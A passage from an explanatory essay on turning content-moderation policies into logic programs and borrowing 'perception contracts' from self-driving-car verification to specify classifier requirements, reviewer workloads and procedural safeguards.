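Translating a policy into logic may be most useful before any post arrives. Four yes-or-no facts have only 16 combinations, and the program above marks three of them as violations, all involving an attack because of religion. In the first, the post neither quotes nor condemns the attack, which is the case the drafters had in mind. In the second, the post quotes the attack without condemning it, which catches the newspaper and the survivor. In the third, the post condemns the attack but paraphrases it instead of quoting it. A policy team that read these three would find two probable mistakes in the clause without labelling any posts.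 With 20 facts there would be too many combinations to read, but a solver can search them for conflicts between rules.

The logic also requires a decision about how to treat missing information. Under the rules above, the quoted insult followed by "Wow" is a violation, because nothing shows that the poster condemns it. Rewriting the first rule to require evidence of approval would reverse the outcome. The written clause doesn't determine which version is right, so the programmer has to choose one.

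A solver can also find that the rules allow more than one outcome. This happened in 94 of the 300 airline cases because the rules didn't specify which of a passenger's bags was free, so the researchers added an instruction to choose the cheapest result. Meta says it "may remove" posts whose intention is unclear, and a logic program could likewise permit both outcomes for those posts. A test could then accept either answer, which is closer to the written policy than a reference label that allows only one. The platform would still need a rule for choosing between them, and no choice is as obviously fair to everyone as charging the lowest baggage fee.

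### Starting from the whole system

All these methods need someone or something to judge whether a post is an attack. Engineers of self-driving cars avoid a similar problem with pedestrians. As Seshia and colleagues recommend, they specify what the whole car must do and then work out what that requires of the part that perceives objects.

A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can slow down by 5 metres per second every second needs 40 metres to stop, plus 10 metres if it takes half a second to react. Suppose it brakes as soon as it estimates that an obstacle is within 60 metres. It will stop in time if it doesn't overestimate the distance by more than 10 metres as it approaches. This kind of derived requirement is called a *perception contract*. It's precise, it doesn't define "pedestrian", and engineers can test it with a tape measure. It also separates harmful errors from harmless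 ones, such as overestimating the distance by 30 metres when the obstacle is 200 metres away.

When a system is too complicated for such a calculation, engineers can simulate it. VerifAI, a toolkit from Seshia's group at Berkeley, searches for simulated scenes in which the whole system breaks its requirement. Engineers can then look for the perception errors that caused the failures.

To do the same for moderation, a platform would need an outcome it can state without the policy's vague words, and a way to calculate how the classifier's errors affect that outcome. A limit on reviewers' workload meets the first condition. If users write a million posts a day and reviewers can read 10,000, the classifier must flag at most 1% of posts, which the platform can ensure by raising the threshold. But a classifier that flagged 10,000 posts at random would also meet this requirement. The platform could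 rule that out by also requiring that reviewers see at least 90% of all violations, but then someone again has to decide what counts as a violation.

A program can also measure the share of removals that the platform reverses on appeal. A platform could require this share to stay below 5%, but it could meet that target by rejecting more appeals. TikTok, for example, at first rejected Full Fact's appeal over its video. The share also doesn't account for attacks that stay up.

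Outcomes outside the platform are closer to a policy's purpose. A clause about religion might be meant to prevent violence, or to keep members of religious minorities from leaving the platform. Assaults and departures are both easier to count than attacks in posts, but they fail the second condition because nothing like the braking distance connects them to a classifier's errors. Nobody can calculate how many missed insults lead to one assault, or how many wrongful removals drive away one user, so engineers can't derive a limit on the miss rate. Violence also depends on elections, wars and the police, so a platform couldn't tell from the number of assaults whether its classifier was working.

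Requirements on procedure are more promising. A platform can require that a person read a post before the account is suspended, that every removal produce a notice naming the rule, and that a different reviewer handle each appeal. These requirements apply to the ordinary software around the classifier, so engineers can specify them completely and, in principle, prove that the software meets them. The guarantees hold no matter how often the classifier is wrong. They can ensure that a person reads the survivor's post before her account is suspended, although the post may still be removed.
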